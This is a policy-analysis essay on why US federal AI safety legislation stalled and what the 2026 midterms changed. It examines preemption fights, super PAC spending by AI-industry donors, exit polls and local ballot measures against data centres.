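The moratorium's supporters had to win at every stage. Reconciliation spared them the Senate's 60-vote requirement, and they won in the House and with the parliamentarian, but opponents stopped the moratorium by winning a single vote in the Senate. If opponents had lost that vote, they might have had another chance in the House, where the budget bill had passed by one vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had said she would oppose the bill if it came back with the moratorium in it.

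Anyone trying to block a measure has this advantage, which is why the White House could use it against Fiefia. It is also temporary. Supporters of preemption tried again with the defence bill, the executive order and the June draft, and opponents had to organise each time. If preemption had passed even once, opponents would have needed a majority in both chambers and probably a president's signature to undo it.

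Opponents of a bill don't need to agree on what should replace it. After the AI moratorium's defeat in 2025, Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group, said, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want" (AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*). By autumn 2026, several members of the coalition that opposed the moratorium were backing different federal bills. Hawley wanted to let people sue over hacking by AI agents, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, Cantwell had a framework with mandatory incident reports, and Blackburn had a package on child safety, artists' rights and alleged bias against conservatives.

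In a statement published in Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Davis, who had fought to save state AI laws in 2025, praised her package, which would end the "50-state patchwork". He could consistently object to losing state laws for nothing and accept losing them for federal rules he liked. But those rules included audits for political bias, which many of the civil society groups on his side in 2025 would not have chosen.

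Losing the support of state officials may matter even more than these disagreements. Governors and attorneys general fought the moratorium because it threatened their powers. A federal safety law wouldn't increase those powers, and strong preemption would give state officials a reason to oppose it. Supporters of a federal law therefore can't count on the part of the 2025 coalition that had the most influence with Republican senators. No one with an audience like Bannon's has asked that audience to phone Congress every day in favour of a safety bill, so it's hard to know whether such pressure would work as well for passing a bill as it did for blocking the moratorium.

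### Do members simply disagree?

Congress may have failed to act because its members want different things, in which case more public pressure for "regulation" wouldn't help much. The number of competing proposals supports this view. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bills on frontier safety, kill switches, liability, data centres and jobs, ranging from voluntary reporting of flaws to a pause in advanced development. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* found disputes within the parties as well as between them. Trump met Cruz and Blackburn on 20 July about a combined AI package but did not endorse it at the meeting.

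Members of Congress disagree less about the central duties in a safety bill than the number of proposals suggests. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by November. Blackburn and Sanders could want different laws and still both accept incident reporting.

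Procedure has held up even the less controversial parts of the package. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the June draft, as a single bill, could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of it had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Committee leaders have also resisted a proposal for a single House panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions. Two months isn't long for a bill to wait in an election year, though, so this delay is only modest evidence that procedure is the main obstacle.

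Preemption, a substantive dispute about who should regulate AI, has held up the FRONTIER Act more than any other disagreement. Developers want one set of rules and may accept stricter duties to get it. Many state officials and safety groups will accept a federal law only if states can go further. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, said the question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, and Fiefia wanted states to keep control of issues such as deepfakes and children's safety.

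Trahan's change to a federal floor could satisfy many of the people who defeated the moratorium, but it gives up the main thing the industry wanted from the bill and may lose her Obernolte's support. House Republicans accepted a floor in the KIDS Act in June, so they don't reject the idea in principle. But parents will come to Washington to argue for child safety, while few voters have strong feelings about whether California or the Commerce Department should receive a developer's incident reports.

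## Did the 2026 midterm elections turn concern about AI into political power?

Opponents of data centres won political power in the elections of 3 November 2026. Voters approved nearly every local measure to restrict new sites, and many candidates had turned against data centres before voting began. Supporters of AI safety bills gained less. The next Congress will include two people who wrote state AI laws and Democratic majorities that have promised to investigate AI companies, but President Trump can still veto federal bills. There is also little sign that voters chose candidates for their views on safety plans or audits.

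### What the exit polls measured

NBC News' exit poll asked voters how much data centres had mattered in their vote for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% called them "crucial" and another 33% called them a "major" factor. News reports disagree about whether the question covered AI separately. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the topic as AI data centres, while The Free Press Journal describes it as AI and data centres. If the question mentioned AI separately, the 56% who gave one of those two answers could include people who worried about AI but had no opinion on data centres. It could also include some who wanted more data centres, although 76% of voters opposed a new one in their community.

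CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The television networks have long shared exit poll data, so this may not be independent confirmation.

Many more voters called other issues a major factor. Roughly nine in ten said so of government corruption, and about as many of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When voters had to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. In an NBC poll in October, only 3% named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. As in earlier polls on salience, far more people expressed concern when they didn't have to choose between issues.

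AI ranked fairly low among voters' issues in the 2026 midterms. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues, while 84% said the same of the economy.

Polls also differ on how many people think AI is harmful. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would harm society more than help it, according to a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 57% of adults called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Democrats worry more about AI and did well in November, but that can't explain the whole gap, because only 63% of Democrats in the October poll called AI bad. The wording probably explains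 some of it, because NBC asked voters for a prediction, and someone who finds AI useful now may still expect it to do harm later.

### Two networks of AI money

Two rival networks of super PACs, both funded largely by people in the AI industry, spent heavily on congressional races.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of separate state laws | Stricter rules, without overriding state laws |
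| Best-known donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars to reward allies in both parties and punish supporters of strict regulation. One of its targets, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, lost his seat. A few defeats can influence many legislators' votes if they expect supporting regulation to bring millions of dollars in attack advertisements.

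Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for a Democratic nomination in Manhattan. The two networks together spent $21.3 million on his race, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% to Micah Lasher's 39.1% (HR NEWS, 2026).

The industry's money may not have caused Bores's defeat. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against him, while Public First's network spent between $13 million and $15 million for him. But a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher, who also had the support of Governor Hochul and the retiring incumbent. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run against the AI industry.

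The victory cost Leading the Future donations. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman dropped plans to give the group another $25 million. Ron Conway, the investor who had reportedly worked to defeat SB 1047, said in October that he would not donate again. Both networks then largely avoided close contests. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

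The main exception was South Carolina, where a super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. Fairshake spent $166 million on the midterms, and Sherrod Brown won back a seat in the Senate.

### What the networks' victories show

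Leading the Future's record of 41 wins from 48 candidates is weak evidence of its influence, because many of those candidates ran in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning can expect 38 victories even if its advertisements persuade nobody.

Money could matter more in the primaries for those seats. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Leading the Future backed three candidates in contested primaries in reliably Republican districts. One of them, Aaron Flint of Montana, won by 30 points after the network spent $877,000 on advertisements. In the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), his opponent Al Olszewski said that "as a grassroots person" he could not compete with such sums. But Flint also had Trump's endorsement, and advertising alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point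 margin.

The advertisements also make it hard to treat these results as votes on AI, because they usually avoided the subject, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. In one, Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams of Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA", while another called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's side took a similar approach, quoting Trump's praise of Celeste Maloy, one of its Republican candidates, in an advertisement for her.

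Some winners then disappointed their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who came out in favour of state AI regulation. McAdams called for "federal guardrails". The network's spending may still have given it access to them, which would help when it wants to weaken a bill.

Public First's best-known winners were Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Wiener won in San Francisco, where a Republican had no realistic chance. Rutinel's race is a better test, because a Republican had narrowly won his district in 2024 and Rutinel made his work on AI laws central to his campaign. His record didn't prevent him from winning, but in a year when Democrats won Senate seats in Texas and South Carolina, he might have won without mentioning AI.

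### Does one developer's money count as grassroots support?

Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's nonprofit arm had raised, according to Scripps News (2026). The company barred the nonprofit from spending its donation on elections. This condition has a limited effect, because Anthropic can pay for staff and issue campaigns while other donors pay for election advertisements.

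This resembles Olson's example of a member with a large enough stake to pay for a collective good alone. It is not grassroots mobilisation, because it doesn't require ordinary people to do anything. Whatever Anthropic's motives, a network that gets half its money from one developer would find it hard to campaign for a law the developer opposed.

Public First also has undisclosed donors, so outsiders can't check how many ordinary people contribute. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that started in June to oppose Leading the Future, has backing from labour unions, which gives it at least an indirect connection to people who pay dues.

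A legislator who supports a safety bill can now expect money to help her if Leading the Future attacks her, so members may not have to defend her themselves. Bores's defeat shows that the money may not be enough, though, and the legislator would still get few calls from constituents about the bill.

### The local campaigns against data centres

The largest local organising on AI so far has been against data centres. Two years before the election, few people had heard of data centres, according to PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026). By October 2026, a website that tracks the opposition had counted at least 268 local groups in 37 states and claimed they were organising more than 300,000 people, according to Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026).

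On paper, that is about the size of Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in the mid-1980s, but the comparison overstates the strength of the data centre groups. They average more than 1,100 people each, which suggests that the total includes many who only joined an online group. Most of the groups also want to stop a particular project, whereas MADD's chapters shared one national demand.

These groups can point legislators and companies to the 41 local measures to restrict data centres that were on ballots in ten states on election day, according to a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC. Ohio had 21 of them. Some were outright bans, while others imposed a temporary moratorium, limited energy use or required voters to approve any new site. A few only advised officials to act.

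Opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 contests. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, including data centres. Other counts differ slightly:

- Reason found that opponents had won all but two of 41 contests.
- The news service Stateline reported late on election night that 33 measures had passed or were leading, with about a dozen still uncounted.
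- Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, cites a tracker by Redbud Consulting that listed close to 40 successful measures.
- Bloomberg's story gives 43 cities that voted for restrictions.

The counts vary partly because some were made before all the results were in. Trackers may also disagree about which measures to include. Survey researchers writing in The Conversation, for example, included a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. Whichever count is used, restrictions passed nearly everywhere they were on the ballot. But measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so a similar vote in every American town would probably have been closer.

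Most opponents are worried about effects on their own area. The researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in August and asked them to explain their views in their own words. Environmental damage came up most often, at 28%, followed by quality of life, including noise, at 15% and utility bills at 10%. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. A September poll by The New York Times and Siena University had similar results, with 32% citing water or the environment and 18% a general distrust or dislike of AI, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026).

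### Did AI decide any races?

Researchers writing in The Conversation suggested that Republicans may have lost votes because of their ties to an unpopular industry. In their August survey, 48% of people who opposed local data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Many opponents were already Democrats, but opposition to data centres still predicted an intention to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

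These controls help, but the published article doesn't mention controlling for at least two likely causes of both opinions, approval of Trump and personal finances. Trump praised data centres throughout the campaign, so people who had turned against him may have turned against data centres too. People struggling with electricity bills had a reason to blame both the president and a nearby data centre. The article also doesn't estimate how many votes data centres might have changed.

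A YouGov/Economist poll comes closer to isolating the effect, because it compared people who lived near a data centre with everybody else. Between May and October, the share of those living within about a mile who planned to vote Democratic rose from 54% to 61%, while the national share rose from 53% to 55%. The national trend doesn't explain the other five points. However, few people live that close to a data centre, so chance could easily account for much of the difference.

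A small group of voters can decide a close race. Each person who switches parties moves the margin by two votes, since one side loses a vote and the other gains it. Write *s* for the share of voters who care most about data centres and *f* for the fraction of them who switch to the Democrats because of it:

*change in margin* = 2 × *s* × *f*.

If a third of the 3% in NBC's October poll switched from Republicans to Democrats, the Democrats' margin would improve by two points. If a tenth of the 23% in the exit poll did, it would improve by 4.6 points. Nobody has measured the share who switched, though, and most of these voters probably supported Democrats already.

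The Democrats had a large lead for reasons other than AI. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* put them 11 points ahead in July, when 39% of likely voters approved of Trump's performance. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and emphasised inflation and tariffs. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told The Hill that attempts to call it an AI or data centre election were "just wish-casting". He has an interest in saying so, but the national figures support his view.

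Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult districts were more likely to try the message.

The evidence is strongest in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after attacking his support for tax breaks for data centre developers. Earlier in the year, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had called data centres an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The committee's assessment is more believable than Democrats' claims after the election, because it was trying to get Husted elected. Climate Power, a campaign group, commissioned an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's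 *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). In the September poll by The New York Times and Siena, voters nationally had trusted the two parties about equally on the issue.

Republicans probably lost some votes over data centres, but none of this shows that the issue changed who won a particular race. It had a clearer effect on what candidates said before the election. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Washington Post analysis showing that online posts about data centres by candidates in both parties went from mostly positive in 2024 to mostly negative in 2026.

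Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced a halt to new data centre permits, and still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought Abbott might have done better if he had changed his position earlier, but doubted he would have won, given the size of his defeat.

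### Would the same voters support a safety bill?

In a September Quinnipiac poll reported in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails on AI development. The pollster described the alternative as a candidate who was "more go, go, go", which few people would find attractive. The question also didn't measure whether guardrails would matter more to voters than a candidate's party or economic policy.

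The two kinds of concern overlap. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good generally opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. One opponent in the August survey wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to the argument for SB 1047. In October's ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned extinction in his victory speech. A candidate who campaigned on those dangers would find many voters already concerned about them.

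Local organising against data centres will be harder to transfer to AI safety laws. A town that has banned data centres has solved its own problem, and its residents gain no more from a law on safety plans than anyone else does. The new Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas all promised moratoriums on data centre construction. If the governors keep those promises, companies may have less computing power or may build in other states, but neither outcome would give anyone the power to check whether a model is safe.

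AI safety groups could offer to support local campaigns against data centres in return for help with a bill, but they might lose allies among the developers by doing so. Illinois passed mandatory audits with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies need enormous amounts of computing power, and would probably be less willing to cooperate with a coalition trying to stop construction.

### What the new majorities have promised

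Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Legislation to override state AI laws will need Democratic leaders' approval, and safety bills will be more likely to get a hearing.

Most of the promises so far are to investigate. Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would have to "plant new forests" to print all their subpoenas. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats and outside groups expect to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, how federal agencies use AI surveillance, and sales of advanced chips to China. The new majority can act fastest through investigations because the president can't veto a hearing or a subpoena. Hearings could also keep the issue in the news, as Ribicoff's did for car safety.

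Promises to legislate are vaguer. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, said Democrats must make it a "top priority" to protect jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission whom Public First supported, promised federal standards for transparency and accountability. In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer defeated Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee, to remain Democratic leader. Schumer has not said whether he supports such a committee.

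Even if every Democrat supported it, a safety bill would still need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the same point after the election when he urged advocates to build a broad coalition. The bill would then go to Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If all members vote, that is 290 in the House, 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have. Sponsors could instead attach safety rules to a bill Trump wants to sign, such as the annual defence bill, but supporters of preemption tried the same tactic in 2025 and failed. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act faces the same obstacles.

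States can act without the president's signature. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and gained full control of six more state governments. They also won attorney general posts in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which could matter for enforcing AI laws. However, many of these candidates campaigned on data centres and digital surveillance, and a new governor could keep those promises without requiring safety plans from frontier developers.
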